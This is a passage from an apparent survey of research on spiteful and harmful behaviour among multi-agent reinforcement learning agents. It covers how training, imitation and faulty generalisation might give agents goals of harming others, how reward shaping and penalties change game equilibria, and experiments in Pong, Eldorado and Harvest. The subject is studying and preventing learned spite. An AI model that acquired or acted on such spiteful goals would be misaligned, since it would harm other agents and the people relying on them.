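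In one set of runs, players faced two versions of the game. In one, their actions barely affected each other (κ = 0.001), and in the other, the researchers varied κ from −0.9 to 0.9. The stable w stayed near zero when the varied κ was between −0.1 and 0.1. Otherwise it had the same sign as κ and grew with its size, so games in which players' actions hurt one another produced spite. When players spent only about a tenth of their time in a strongly competitive game (κ = −0.75) and the rest in one with κ = 0.05, the population still became spiteful, and more time in the competitive game hardly changed w. An equal mix of κ = −0.5 and κ = 0.5 produced altruism.

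These results depend on the size of the fee, which the researchers chose to make the effect appear. They used roughly the smallest value at which populations almost always settled on a player with a weight. In the runs with κ = 0.001, the fee for each distinct action was 0.001, a hundred times the charge for calculating best responses. The researchers concede that this gap may look unrealistically large. The fee represents the energy that animals spend on thinking. Its nearest counterpart in a neural network might be a bias towards simple policies, but the simulations do not test this.

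### Who meets whom

Spite fails in a large population where agents meet at random. Harmers and peaceful agents face the same mix of opponents, so harmers always end up 1 point behind on average. Harmers can do better if each type tends to meet the other, because peaceful agents then suffer most of the attacks. If agents meet the opposite type with probability r and otherwise meet at random, spite spreads when r is greater than the points an agent loses by harming divided by the points its victim loses. This threshold is 1/3 in the harm game.

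Agents can create a similar pattern themselves by learning whom to approach. *Prejudice driven spite* (Patra, Zephania and Chakraborty, 2025) lists changing networks among the factors that let spite persist. In one simulation of such a network, 50 agents, half of them spiteful at the start, play a game with the same structure as the harm game. In each round, every agent chooses another to visit and the two play. The visitor becomes more likely to return if it earned a lot, while the influence of earlier visits slowly fades. Occasionally, an agent compares its average payoff per encounter with that of an agent it has met, and copies the other's strategy if the other did better.

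All the agents learn to visit peaceful ones, so spiteful agents rarely meet each other, while peaceful agents receive visits from both kinds. In a simplified version, each agent visits one other, and a lone spiteful agent visits a peaceful one. With the harm game's payoffs, the spiteful agent averages 3, because nobody visits it and its only encounter is its own attack. Its victim typically has two peaceful encounters worth 4 each and the attack, worth 1, so it also averages 3. If the damage were above 3, the attacker would be ahead and its victim would copy it. Spite should therefore invade when the damage is more than three times the cost, and the harm game is exactly at that threshold.

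In the full simulation, whose results were averaged over 200 runs of a million rounds each, every population became either entirely peaceful or entirely spiteful. Spite took over when the damage to the victim was large enough compared with the loss to the spiteful agent, and a single spiteful agent could start the spread. When agents copied whoever had the highest total payoff instead of the highest average, spite always died out, because spiteful agents received few visits and their totals stayed low. Spite also failed to take over when agents forgot old visits ten times more slowly, because they kept returning to partners that had turned spiteful.

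In this model, agents use reinforcement learning only to choose partners, and spite spreads through copying. An agent that learned from its own payoffs whether to attack would still find that each attack lowers its payoff by 1 point. The risk is therefore greatest when designers train a population and regularly replace weaker agents with copies of stronger ones. Ranking agents by average payoff per encounter would favour spite more than ranking them by total payoff.

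Patra and colleagues find a sudden rise in spite in a model where players do not choose their partners. Players play the ultimatum game as both proposer and responder. Each player's offer is either high (half of the money) or low (a tenth), and the smallest share it will accept is also either high or low. A player is called spiteful if it makes low offers but demands high ones. Players are also either prejudiced or unprejudiced, and prejudiced players treat their own kind better and outsiders worse. When a prejudiced player meets another prejudiced player, it raises a low offer by an amount e and lowers a high demand by the same amount.

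The outcome changes abruptly at e = 0.2, half the gap between the high and low offers. With e = 0.15, two prejudiced spiteful players offer each other 0.25 but demand 0.35, so both reject and get nothing. With e = 0.25, they offer 0.35 and demand 0.25, so both accept. In populations of 100 under strong selection, spite was rare below the threshold, but above it about half the players were spiteful and nearly all were prejudiced.

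Most of this spite probably does little harm. Above the threshold, prejudiced players all accept each other's offers, so once nearly everyone is prejudiced, there are few outsiders left to reject. High demands can then persist because they rarely lead to a rejection and so barely reduce the payoffs of the players who hold them. Favouritism is also essential to the sharp rise in spite. Patra and colleagues say that this rise did not occur when players only treated outsiders worse, although they do not present those results in detail.

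Rivalry between groups might have stronger effects. Macé and colleagues suggest that training could make agents that belong to groups spiteful towards outsiders if they compete for scarce resources or if their survival depends on how well their group does relative to others. They offer this as an analogy with human evolution and do not test it.

### Imitation and faulty generalisation

Agents can also learn from human behaviour, and people often take revenge even when it brings them no benefit. Macé and colleagues argue that a system trained to copy such people could acquire a wish to retaliate, because doing so would help it predict their behaviour. The risk is greater for vengefulness than for generalised spite, because the people the system copies would seldom attack without provocation but would often punish unfair offers or broken promises.

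A system that copies human behaviour may not copy the motive behind it, and it may also copy human mistakes. Macé and colleagues note that negotiators often overestimate how much their interests conflict with the other side's. A system that learned from them might harm its counterpart on the false assumption that this is the only way to gain.

Faulty generalisation could produce spite even if training gave it little or no reward. In a two-player zero-sum game, an agent that wants to raise its own score and one that wants to lower its opponent's behave identically and receive identical rewards, so training cannot favour one over the other. They would behave differently in the harm game, where the first would leave its opponent alone and the second would attack. Macé and colleagues worry that training on many zero-sum games could push agents towards wanting to lower their opponents' scores.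 They also suggest that a fixed desire to punish could be simpler for a network to learn than a rule for working out when punishment is beneficial, but they report no experiment on either idea.

An agent that learns spite early may lose it in later training. Macé and colleagues consider two possibilities. If early tendencies become lasting goals, designers need to prevent spite near the start of training, which requires predicting both which tendencies will emerge and what goals they will lead to. If the order of training matters little, the final goals depend on the reward and the network's built-in biases, so designers should check whether the reward favours harm. They say some findings would count against the whole concern, such as evidence that networks never learn tendencies that depend on whether other agents get what they want, even after long training in mixed-motive games.

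## What a change of reward does to a game's equilibria

An agent with a spiteful preference harms others because its reward makes harm worthwhile. Changing the reward can remedy this, but not every change works. One well-known kind of shaping cannot remove a spiteful equilibrium, however large the shaping rewards are, and some penalties only replace one harmful equilibrium with another. The harm game is simple enough that the effect of each kind of term can be calculated.

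### Shaping that preserves every equilibrium

In potential-based shaping, the designer gives every state s a number Φᵢ(s), called its potential for agent i, and adds this term to the reward:

Fᵢ(s, s′) = γ·Φᵢ(s′) − Φᵢ(s)

Over a run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted terms add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so all but the first cancel. The agent's return changes by −Φ(s₀), whatever any agent does.

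For example, suppose two agents play the harm game repeatedly with γ = 0.9. The designer gives a potential of 10 to the state in which nobody attacked in the last round, and 0 to every other state. An agent's shaping reward is then −10 for breaking the peace, −1 for each round it stays at peace, and 9 for restoring peace. If the opponent stays peaceful, an agent that attacks once and then stops collects −10 + 0.9 × 9 = −1.9 in shaping. An agent that stays peaceful for both rounds collects the same total, −1 − 0.9 = −1.9, so the shaping adds no net penalty for the attack.

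Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, used this cancellation to prove that potential-based shaping leaves a game's Nash equilibria unchanged. If the other agents' policies are fixed, shaping changes the return of all of an agent's policies by the same amount, so its best response stays the same. This holds no matter how many agents receive shaping.

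Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, proved conversely that any term added on state transitions changes the equilibria of some game unless the term is potential-based. Their proof uses a game with two routes to the same state, where an agent collects more of the added term on one route than on the other. They set the original reward to favour the other route by half that difference, so the shaping reverses the agent's choice. A term that is not potential-based may still leave the equilibria of a particular game unchanged. The energy-market bonus, for instance, left the pure equilibria of its game in place.

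When an episode ends, the last potential has no later term to cancel it. Bahrpeyma explains that whatever remains must not depend on the agents' actions, and the standard solution is to set the potential to zero in every terminal state. If an episode of the repeated harm game could end with a potential of 10, the agents would have an added incentive to finish in peace, and the guarantee would no longer apply. With the potentials set correctly, no policy can gain by going round in a loop, so the bicycle-riding agent would have gained nothing by riding in circles.

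This guarantee is a drawback for a designer who wants to remove spite. Between relative-payoff agents (w = −1), mutual harm is the only equilibrium of the harm game, and no choice of potentials can alter that. Potentials can help only if the game already has a better equilibrium, by influencing which equilibrium the agents learn.

Devlin and Kudenko demonstrated this in a small game with two Q-learning agents. The first agent chooses between a safe branch, which gives a reward of 9, and a risky one. On the risky branch, the agents receive 10 if they pick the same action and lose 10 if they don't. Taking the safe branch is an equilibrium, and so is taking the risky branch and matching. Mismatching is not, because the first agent would do better by switching to the safe branch.

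| Added term | What the agents learned |
|---|---|
| None | The best equilibrium 72% of the time |
| Potentials that rise towards matching | The best equilibrium 100% of the time |
| Potentials that rise towards mismatching | The safe equilibrium; the best one 0% of the time |
| Plain bonuses that rise towards mismatching | Mismatching |

Badly chosen potentials led the agents to a worse equilibrium but couldn't make them mismatch, whereas plain bonuses could. The agents received a bonus of 10 for entering the risky branch and another 30 for mismatching there. Mismatching therefore earned 30 in total after the loss of 10, while matching earned only 20. The bonuses made mismatching stable even though it was self-destructive by the original reward, under which no self-destructive behaviour had been stable.

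Potential-based shaping can affect which equilibrium agents reach because the potentials act like initial value estimates. Devlin and Kudenko extended an earlier single-agent proof to show that a Q-learner with this shaping behaves exactly like an unshaped one whose initial estimates are higher by Φ(s) in each state. A bad starting point only delays learning for one agent in a fixed environment, but when several agents are learning, it changes what they all experience, and they may never find the equilibrium they would otherwise have reached.

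Abboud and Gal prove a related result for a designer who replaces the reward. If the new reward ranks all possible runs in the same order as the old one, each agent's best responses and the game's equilibria stay the same. Their proof assumes that the environment is deterministic, and that the opponents' behaviour is too once their policies are fixed. Such a replacement may speed up learning, but it too preserves any spiteful equilibrium.

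### Penalties and weights large enough to stop harm

Penalties on particular acts and weights on other agents' payoffs can change a game's equilibria, and here that is their purpose. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, compares this kind of shaping to a road toll. Drivers choose between a road that always costs 1 and a road that costs x, the share of traffic on it. Selfish drivers all take the second road, which then costs each of them 1, although an even split would lower the average cost to 0.75. A toll of x on the second road raises its apparent cost to 2x, and the drivers split evenly. Potential-based shaping preserves a game's equilibria, so it could not have produced the even split, which was not an equilibrium before the toll.

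In the harm game, an attack changes the reward of an agent with weight w by −1 − 3w, whether or not the other agent attacks. Attacking therefore raises the agent's reward only when w is below −1/3.

An act penalty p reduces the gain to −1 − 3w − p. If the designer instead adds a weight v on the other agent's payoff, the gain becomes −1 − 3(w + v). Harm stops paying once either term is large enough:

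| Agent's weight w | Gain from harming | Act penalty p must exceed | Added weight v must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | No penalty needed | No weight needed |
| −1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1/6 |
| −1 | 2 | 2 | 2/3 |
| −2 | 5 | 5 | 5/3 |

If both agents' penalties are above the threshold, each does best by not attacking, whatever the other does, so mutual peace is the only equilibrium of a single round. A penalty below the threshold doesn't change the equilibrium, so with p = 1.9, two relative-payoff agents still harm each other in every round. If only one agent's penalty is above the threshold, that agent stops attacking while the other continues, and they earn 1 and 3 respectively on the original reward.

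In the harm game, a toll would subtract 3 from the attacker's reward, equal to the damage the attack causes. This would deter any agent with w above −4/3, so the designer doesn't need to know exactly how spiteful the agents are.

The penalty and the added weight behave differently when attacks become more destructive. Suppose a relative-payoff agent finds a way to destroy 10 of the other agent's points by giving up 1 of its own. The attack is now worth 9 to it, and a penalty of 3 no longer stops it. If an attack loses the attacker c points and destroys h of the other agent's, the penalty needed to deter it must exceed −c − w·h. This threshold grows with the damage, so a fixed penalty has to be large enough for the worst attack available. An added weight must instead exceed −c/h − w. For an agent with w = −1, an added weight of 1 cancels the spiteful preference completely and deters attacks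 of any size, provided that they also reduce the agent's own payoff.

However, the weight also changes the behaviour of agents that were never spiteful. A selfish agent with an added weight of 1 would give up 2 points to bring another agent 3, and others might exploit this. An act penalty does not change a selfish agent's behaviour in a single round.

Garrido-Merchán gives a similar example for the prisoner's dilemma. If each agent's reward becomes the sum of both agents' rewards, mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium. He adds that a designer should report such an added reward term as a change to the problem, not as a faster way of solving it.

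### Penalties on joint outcomes

A designer may be unable to tell who did what, or may care mainly about avoiding the worst result. An outcome penalty P for each agent when both of them harm looks like a reasonable substitute for an act penalty. For two relative-payoff agents, the row player's reward becomes:

| | Opponent leaves alone | Opponent harms |
|---|---|---|
| **Leave alone** | 0 | −2 |
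| **Harm** | 2 | −P |

If P is below 2, harming is still better whatever the other agent does, and both agents incur the penalty every round. If P is above 2, an agent does best to submit when the other harms, but still does best to harm an agent that leaves it alone. This is the game of Chicken, named after a contest in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses.

The game now has two equilibria in which neither agent randomises. In each, one agent harms and the other submits, so they earn 3 and 1 on the original reward. Both earn more than the 0 they earned before, but one agent still harms the other in every round, and raising P further doesn't help the victim.

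In a third equilibrium, both agents randomise. If the opponent harms with probability q, leaving it alone earns −2q on average and harming it earns 2(1 − q) − Pq. The two are equal when q = 2/P. With P = 10, each agent harms 20% of the time:

- both leave each other alone in 64% of plays
- exactly one harms in 32%
- both harm in 4%

The penalised outcome would fall from 100% of plays to 4%, but some harm would still occur in 36% of plays. A designer who tracked only the penalised outcome would miss this. The average original reward would be 3.2 instead of 4. Reducing each agent's rate of harm to 1% would require a penalty of 200.

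Which of these equilibria the agents reach probably depends on how they train. Suppose two separate learners start near the 20% rate, and one begins to harm slightly more. Its opponent now does better by not harming it, which makes harming more attractive to the first agent, and the two drift towards fixed roles as aggressor and victim. In policy self-play, both agents use the same policy, so any rise in its rate of harm also makes the opponent more dangerous, which pushes the rate back towards 20%.

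The reward table above assumes that the designer compares the agents' original payoffs before subtracting the penalty P. If the designer instead subtracts P from both payoffs before comparing them, the two deductions cancel, and the penalty for mutual harm does not change a relative-payoff agent's reward. More generally, under this ordering the penalty lowers the reward of an agent with weight w by only P(1 + w). An act penalty avoids this problem because the designer deducts the penalty for each attack only from the attacker's payoff.

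The result also depends on what counts as a destructive outcome. Suppose both agents lose P whenever either one harms the other. If P is above 2, an agent has no reason to harm a peaceful one, since it would gain 2 and lose P. But if the other agent is going to harm it anyway, it loses P whatever it does, and harming back still gains 2. Mutual peace and mutual harm are therefore both equilibria for any P above 2. If agents begin by acting at random, so that each harms half the time, peace is the better choice once P is above 4. A penalty that large could therefore lead new learners to peace but fail with agents that already expect an attack.

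*Designing Equilibria in Concurrent Games with Social Welfare and Temporal Logic Constraints* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2024) studies how a designer with a limited budget can add rewards so that a game's equilibria have a desired property. In weak implementation, at least one equilibrium has the property. In strong implementation, the game has an equilibrium and every one of its equilibria has the property. For relative-payoff agents in a single round of the harm game, an act penalty above 2 strongly implements peace, the penalty on any harm implements it only weakly, and the penalty on mutual harm alone does not implement it in either sense.

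In one example, two robots travel back and forth between corners of a small grid. Each robot has two equally short routes, one through each of the two middle squares. The robots never meet if they choose different squares, but if they choose the same one, they keep arriving there together and risk a collision. Both patterns are equilibria with the same average payoff of 1/2, because the robots' rewards don't depend on collisions. Assigning each robot a different middle square, with a small extra reward for using it, would remove the equilibrium in which they meet.

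Strong implementation is probably also harder to compute. Gutierrez and colleagues show that, for one restricted class of properties, deciding whether a budget is enough is NP-complete in the weak version, while the strong version is complete for a complexity class believed to be harder. But for a more expressive class of properties, the two versions are equally hard.

### Harm sustained by threats

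Every threshold so far applies to a single round. The folk theorem implies that in repeated play, threats can sustain patterns of harm even between patient selfish agents, as long as each agent averages more than the 1 point per round it could get under constant attack.

Komatsu (2026), in *Symmetric solution of the Bellman optimality equation for repeated harmony game*, works out which of these patterns very simple agents can sustain. A harmony game is one in which cooperating is always better for the player in a single round, and in which a player also earns more if either player, or both, cooperates than if neither does. The harm game is an example, with leaving alone as cooperation. Komatsu's agents remember only what both players did in the previous round, and both follow the same rule. Setting aside ties and random exploration, he proves that exactly three rules are possible at equilibrium:

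| Rule | When the agent harms | Patience needed in the harm game | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Never | None | Lasting peace |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | If exactly one player harmed in the last round | γ above 1/4 | Lasting peace, with one round of mutual harm after a lone attack |
| Frequent handshake | Unless both players harmed in the last round | γ above 1/3 | Peace and mutual harm in alternate rounds |

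The third is a spiteful equilibrium among selfish agents. The players alternate between earning 4 and 0, for an average of 2. An agent that skipped its attack would save 1 point, but the opponent would then attack again in the next round, delaying the return to peace by a round. A patient agent would lose more from that delay than it saved. Neither player profits from the attacks, since 4 is the most that either can earn in any round. Relative-payoff agents, by contrast, each gain reward from attacking.

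In the proof, Komatsu checks only whether an agent could gain by switching to another rule with the same short memory, and he does not cover pairs that follow different rules, such as two players who take turns to attack. Constant mutual harm is not on his list, and longer memories wouldn't add it, because two selfish players who always attack earn 0 and either could get at least 1 by stopping.

Komatsu chose the harmony game because a single-round dilemma becomes one when extra rewards completely resolve it. His result can therefore be used to test whether an act penalty still works in repeated play. Two relative-payoff agents are in a harmony game once p exceeds 2, but by Komatsu's formula they can still sustain the frequent handshake if γ is above (p − 2)/2. For example, a penalty of 3 guarantees peace in a single round, but in repeated play alternating harm remains an equilibrium for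 agents with γ above 1/2. Ruling out that pattern for every γ requires a penalty of at least 4.

Even then, rarer harm remains possible in principle. If two relative-payoff agents both attack in a fraction f of rounds, each earns −p·f on average, while its opponent can hold it to −2. Sufficiently patient agents with long enough memories could therefore use threats to sustain any f below 2/p. With p = 10, they could attack each other in nearly a fifth of rounds. A larger penalty lowers this limit, but no finite penalty reduces it to zero.

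Learning agents rarely end up in such patterns on their own. Komatsu trained pairs of Q-learners in a harmony game with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 and γ = 0.95, running 1,000 trials per setting. When the agents began by acting entirely at random and explored less over time, both always learned unconditional cooperation. An opponent that acts at random doesn't respond to threats, so cooperating is best, just as it is in a single round.

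When the agents explored only 2% of the time from the start, the result depended on their initial estimates. From neutral estimates, both learned unconditional cooperation in 823 trials, win-stay lose-shift in 64 and the frequent handshake in 13. When the initial estimates favoured the frequent handshake, both agents kept to it in 993 trials. Potentials have a similar influence, but state-based potentials could not have set up the same starting point, because they raise the estimates of all actions in a state equally. Komatsu also points out that frequent attacks by trained agents are hard to interpret, because they could be a stable strategy of this kind or a sign that training has not finished.

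Garrido-Merchán uses the repeated prisoner's dilemma to show why memory and patience matter. Agents that can't condition on the past can only repeat an equilibrium of the single round, which in that game means always defecting. In his example, a player that defects forever after one defection can sustain cooperation only if the discount factor γ is at least 1/2. Researchers who compare two algorithms but give only one of them a memory, or who set γ differently, may therefore be measuring the effects of those choices rather than of the algorithms. In the harm game, by contrast, peace is the only equilibrium for selfish agents without memory, but those with memory can also sustain harm. A designer could remove such harm by withholding memory, but the agents could then no longer deter attacks.

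Threats meant to keep the peace can still cause harm. Garrido-Merchán notes that if agents see each other's actions only through noisy signals, they will sometimes punish an innocent partner, whatever punishment rule they follow. A designer who observes occasional attacks between such agents can't conclude that either agent has a spiteful preference or that the equilibrium is harmful.

### Outcomes that training never reaches

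An equilibrium calculation uses every number in the payoff table, including payoffs that the agents never receive, but a learning agent such as a Q-learner updates its estimates only from the actions it takes and the rewards it receives. If the designer attaches a penalty of 1,000 to an outcome that never occurs in training, the penalty changes none of the agent's updates.

Exploration produces some of these outcomes by chance, but joint outcomes are much rarer than individual acts. If two peaceful agents each cause harm by accident in 5% of rounds, both do so at once in only 0.25%. With ten agents and a penalty that applies only when all ten cause harm together, accidents alone would trigger it about once in ten trillion rounds. An act penalty applies whenever an agent tries the act, whatever the other agents do.

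A penalty for mutual harm has less effect on learning when mutual harm is rare. Suppose a relative-payoff agent faces an opponent that harms only by accident, 5% of the time, and the penalty for mutual harm is 10. Harming earns the agent 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 10 = 1.4 on average, and leaving the opponent alone earns −0.1, so the agent learns to harm. The penalty would have to exceed 40 to deter it.

A penalty can also leave agents with outdated estimates. Once agents avoid an outcome, they stop collecting evidence about it, so their estimates of it stop changing and may be wrong if the opponents or payoffs later change. Devlin and Kudenko describe a related risk with potential-based shaping, which may steer agents away from an equilibrium so effectively that they seldom or never experience it and settle for a worse one.

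Rewards that a program learns from the agents' own behaviour have a further weakness, because the program has no data on runs that the agents haven't tried. Abboud and Gal trained a shaping reward this way for agents that had to find paths across a grid without blocking one another. When the agents explored too little, they fell into repetitive movements, and the learned reward began to reinforce those movements. More exploration reduced the problem.

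Agents that learn peace early seldom encounter the period after an attack, and for harmful behaviour this is often the most important gap in their experience. Their policies for that period depend on their initial estimates or, in a neural network, on what carries over from other situations. A designer can fill part of this gap by starting some episodes just after an attack. Komatsu's simulations did something similar by starting every episode with a randomly chosen memory of the previous round. But agents whose initial estimates favoured alternating harm still kept to it when they explored only 2% of the time. They had visited every situation, but had too rarely tried a different action there while their opponent was also behaving differently.

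## Rewards that give weight to other agents' payoffs

In the harm game, a large enough positive weight on the other agent's payoff removes any reason to attack. Researchers have also trained agents with such rewards in video games and grid worlds, mostly between 2015 and 2021. Attacks stopped in some games, but high weights led some agents to give up everything for the others. Another popular design makes agents dislike inequality, which can give them a new reason to attack.

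### Three designs

The simplest design is a fixed other-payoff weight, w. Papers write it in different ways, so their numbers are easy to misread. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, divide an agent's concern between itself and its partner:

Rᵢ′ = (1 − a)·Rᵢ + a·Rⱼ

Dividing by 1 − a shows that w = a/(1 − a), so a = 0.5 means that the agent values both payoffs equally (w = 1). Ivanov, Egorov and Shpilman (2021), in *Balancing Rational and Other-Regarding Preferences in Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, instead mix an agent's own reward with the total for all agents:

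Rᵢ′ = (1 − λ)·Rᵢ + λ·(Rᵢ + Rⱼ) = Rᵢ + λ·Rⱼ

Here λ is simply w, and a setting of 0.5 gives the partner only half as much weight as the agent itself.

Social value orientation, an idea from social psychology, replaces the weight with a target for how rewards should be divided. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, describe each division of rewards by an angle:

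θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

At 0° the agent has all the reward, at 45° it has as much as the others have on average, and at 90° it has nothing. Each agent has a target angle θ* and loses reward when the actual angle differs from it:

Rᵢ′ = Rᵢ − k·|θ* − θ|

The number k sets the strength of the penalty. The angle does not depend on the total payoff, so 4 points each and 1 point each both give 45°. An agent with a target of 90° comes closest to it when it gets nothing and the others get something, however little. Negative targets would reward agents for others' losses, but McKee and colleagues trained agents only with targets from 0° to 90°.

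The third design, inequity aversion, comes from a 1999 model by the economists Fehr and Schmidt. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapted it to Markov games. With N agents, the shaped reward is

Rᵢ′ = Rᵢ − α/(N − 1) · Σ max(Rⱼ − Rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σ max(Rᵢ − Rⱼ, 0)

where the sums run over all the other agents. The first deduction represents envy, because it grows with the lead that others have over the agent. The second represents guilt, because it grows with the agent's own lead. Since agents collect apples at different moments, Hughes and colleagues compare running totals in which older rewards gradually fade.

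With two agents, one can work out how much each design makes an agent value a point for the other, compared with a point for itself:

| Design | Weight on the other's payoff when ahead | Weight when behind |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight | w | w |
| Social value orientation, 45° target | Positive | Negative |
| Inequity aversion | β/(1 − β) | −α/(1 + α) |

A fixed positive weight on the other agent's payoff never gives an agent a reason to lower that payoff. The other two rewards can both make an agent spiteful when it falls behind.

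### From rivalry to cooperation in Pong

The widest range of weights comes from experiments with the video game Pong, in which a player scores when the other misses the ball. In *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015) trained two independent Q-learners that used neural networks to play from the screen image. A player that missed the ball always lost 1, while the reward for scoring varied from +1, as in normal Pong, to −1.

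If the loss of 1 for a miss is treated as the only original reward, the weight w that a player gives to the other player's loss is the negative of the reward for scoring. The study then covers spiteful agents (w = −1, normal Pong), selfish agents (w = 0, no reward for scoring) and prosocial agents (w = 1, both players lose 1 when either misses).

| Weight w | Hits per rally | Frames before the next serve |
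|---|---|---|
| −1 | 7.2 | 114 |
| −0.75 | 7.6 | 129 |
| −0.5 | 6.9 | 148 |
| −0.25 | 4.5 | 276 |
| 0 | 4.3 | 408 |
| 0.25 | 5.2 | 449 |
| 0.5 | 6.2 | 433 |
| 0.75 | 409.5 | 592 |
| 1 | 654.7 | 393 |

The agents' willingness to play changed gradually with the weight. After a point, the player that scored has to restart the game. If it never chooses to, its occasional random actions restart the game after a little over 400 frames. Agents with a negative weight restarted sooner than that, and sooner still as the weight became more negative. Agents with a weight of zero or more restarted only through random actions, because further play could only lose them points.

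Cooperation within a rally, by contrast, appeared suddenly. Raising the weight from 0 to 0.5 lengthened rallies by only two hits, but at 0.75 they lasted for hundreds. Some pairs of agents had learned to stay at the upper edge of the screen and hit the ball straight across, which they could keep up almost indefinitely. They didn't always manage it, so rally lengths at the two highest weights varied between games, with standard deviations of over 500 hits.

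The exact position of the jump is uncertain. Each average comes from only ten test games, and the total reward at stake was smallest at w = 0, which may have weakened learning there. *Multiagent cooperation and competition with deep reinforcement learning* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2017), the journal version of the study, rescaled the rewards so that every setting gave an equally strong training signal, making the comparison fairer.

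### Stopping profitable attacks in Eldorado

The survival game Eldorado, unlike Pong, has a separate harmful action. Two agents search a map for food and water, and each loses health when it runs out of either. An agent receives −1 if it dies and +1 if it survives for 1,000 steps. It can also attack the other agent, which usually removes 1 of the victim's 10 health points and transfers a unit of food and a unit of water to the attacker. Attacking is therefore aggressive but not spiteful, because the attacker benefits.

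A prosocial weight w can still prevent an attack that benefits the attacker. If the attacker gains g and the victim loses h, the attack's value to the attacker is g − w·h, which is negative once w is greater than g/h. The weight has to outweigh a real gain here, whereas in the harm game it only has to cancel a spiteful preference.

Ivanov and colleagues tested this with a method called BAROCCO. Each agent learns to estimate its own future reward from each action and the action's contribution to everyone's reward, then weights the two estimates by 1 − λ and λ. Selfish Q-learners kept attacking and survived for about 800 steps on average. Agents with λ above 0.3 stopped attacking and survived, but at 0.3 or below the fighting returned and survival fell sharply. This suggests that the attacker gained roughly a third of what the victim lost. Ivanov and colleagues repeated each experiment only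 three times, so the threshold is approximate.

The result also depended on the learning algorithm. Actor-critic agents train one network to choose actions and another to estimate their value. In the same game at λ = 1, these agents lived longer in total than selfish ones, but one agent collected all the resources at the other's expense. Q-learners did not have this problem at λ = 1. The actor-critic agents did best at λ = 0.5, where both could survive.

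Adding the partner's reward to an agent's own during training, without BAROCCO's separate estimates, did worse than training selfish agents. Ivanov and colleagues explain that the agents competed to die first. An agent that outlives its partner receives the penalties for both deaths, while one that dies first leaves the episode before the second penalty arrives.

Suppose γ = 0.99 and one agent dies at step 100 and the other at step 200. The first agent's discounted return is −0.37 and the second's is −0.37 − 0.13 = −0.50. Dying first gives the higher return, so a reward meant to make the agents care about each other led them to destroy themselves. BAROCCO avoids this because each agent's estimate includes its partner's expected future rewards, even if the agent dies first. In Harvest, however, where every episode lasts 1,000 steps, the simple mixture did better than all the other methods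 tested.

### When some agents get nothing

At w = 1, an agent maximizes the total reward regardless of who receives it. Ivanov and colleagues show the consequence in a variant of the prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each player 10, but one player can instead take nothing so that the other gets 21. Q-learners cooperated when λ was between 0.4 and 0.8. At 0.9 or above, that player gave up its 10 points to bring its partner 11 more, which is self-destructive by the original reward.

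The same thing happens in larger games. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) mainly studies a different reward, given to agents for influencing what others do. As a comparison, Jaques and colleagues also trained groups of five agents in Cleanup and Harvest with weights from 0 to 2 on the others' rewards. The best weight was 0.85 in both games, and total reward rose as expected. But in Cleanup, some agents never received any reward, and no solution with a total above 20 left every agent with a positive reward. The paper gives 275 as the best total that inequity-averse agents had reached in earlier work.

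McKee and colleagues found a similar pattern with target angles. They trained populations of 30 agents in groups of five on Cleanup and HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest where apples grow in separate patches. Equality is 1 when all agents earn the same and 0 when one agent earns everything.

| Target angle | HarvestPatch reward | HarvestPatch equality | Cleanup reward | Cleanup equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
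| 0° for all | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| 45° for all | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| 90° for all | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Varied, with an average of 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

When every agent had a target of 90°, each preferred to leave the apples to the others. Most agents worked for the group, while a few had to eat the apples against their own preferences. Varied targets made these roles easier to divide because some agents had a stronger preference for eating than others.

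The median agent earned more in varied populations, which McKee and colleagues attribute to diversity. The improvement may also come partly from the average target, because they trained no uniform population with a target of 75°. The only average they tested in both kinds of population was 45°, where varied populations earned 764 and uniform ones 666 in HarvestPatch, and 6 and 1 respectively in Cleanup. Both differences are small compared with the variation among the varied populations.

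Another way to protect the agent that earns least is to maximise its reward instead of the total. Ivanov and colleagues found that agents trained this way survived almost as long as possible in Eldorado. In Harvest, they collected slightly fewer apples than agents that maximised the total, but shared them more evenly. The designer has to identify the lowest earner by comparing expected returns, not the rewards at each step. If two agents take turns collecting apples, the lower reward at every step is 0, so this fair arrangement would have a value of 0 under a step-by-step comparison.

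### Moving agents to a better equilibrium

A prosocial weight can also help when no agent wants to harm another, by leading agents out of an equilibrium that is bad for all of them. In the Stag Hunt used earlier, two hunters get 4 each if both go for the stag and 2 each if both go for hares. If only one goes for the stag, it gets 0 and the other gets 3. With these payoffs, a selfish hunter goes for the stag only if it thinks there is more than a 2/3 chance that its partner will too.

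With w = 1, a hunter values both hunting stag at 8, both hunting hare at 4, and either mismatch at 3. Hunting stag is now worthwhile if the chance that its partner will do the same is at least 1/6. If both hunters begin by choosing at random, the prosocial hunter soon settles on the stag. A selfish partner that learns from experience then does better by joining it. From w = 2 upwards, the prosocial hunter goes for the stag whatever it expects its partner to do.

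Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that in all two-action games with the structure of a Stag Hunt, giving either player's reward more weight on the other's payoff widens the range of starting beliefs that lead to the better equilibrium. If the weight is large enough for one player, that equilibrium becomes the only stable outcome. In their simulations of the two-player game, giving one agent this kind of reward was almost as effective as giving it to both. A designer who controls only one agent can therefore raise that agent's long-run payoff by also rewarding it for its partner's payoff.

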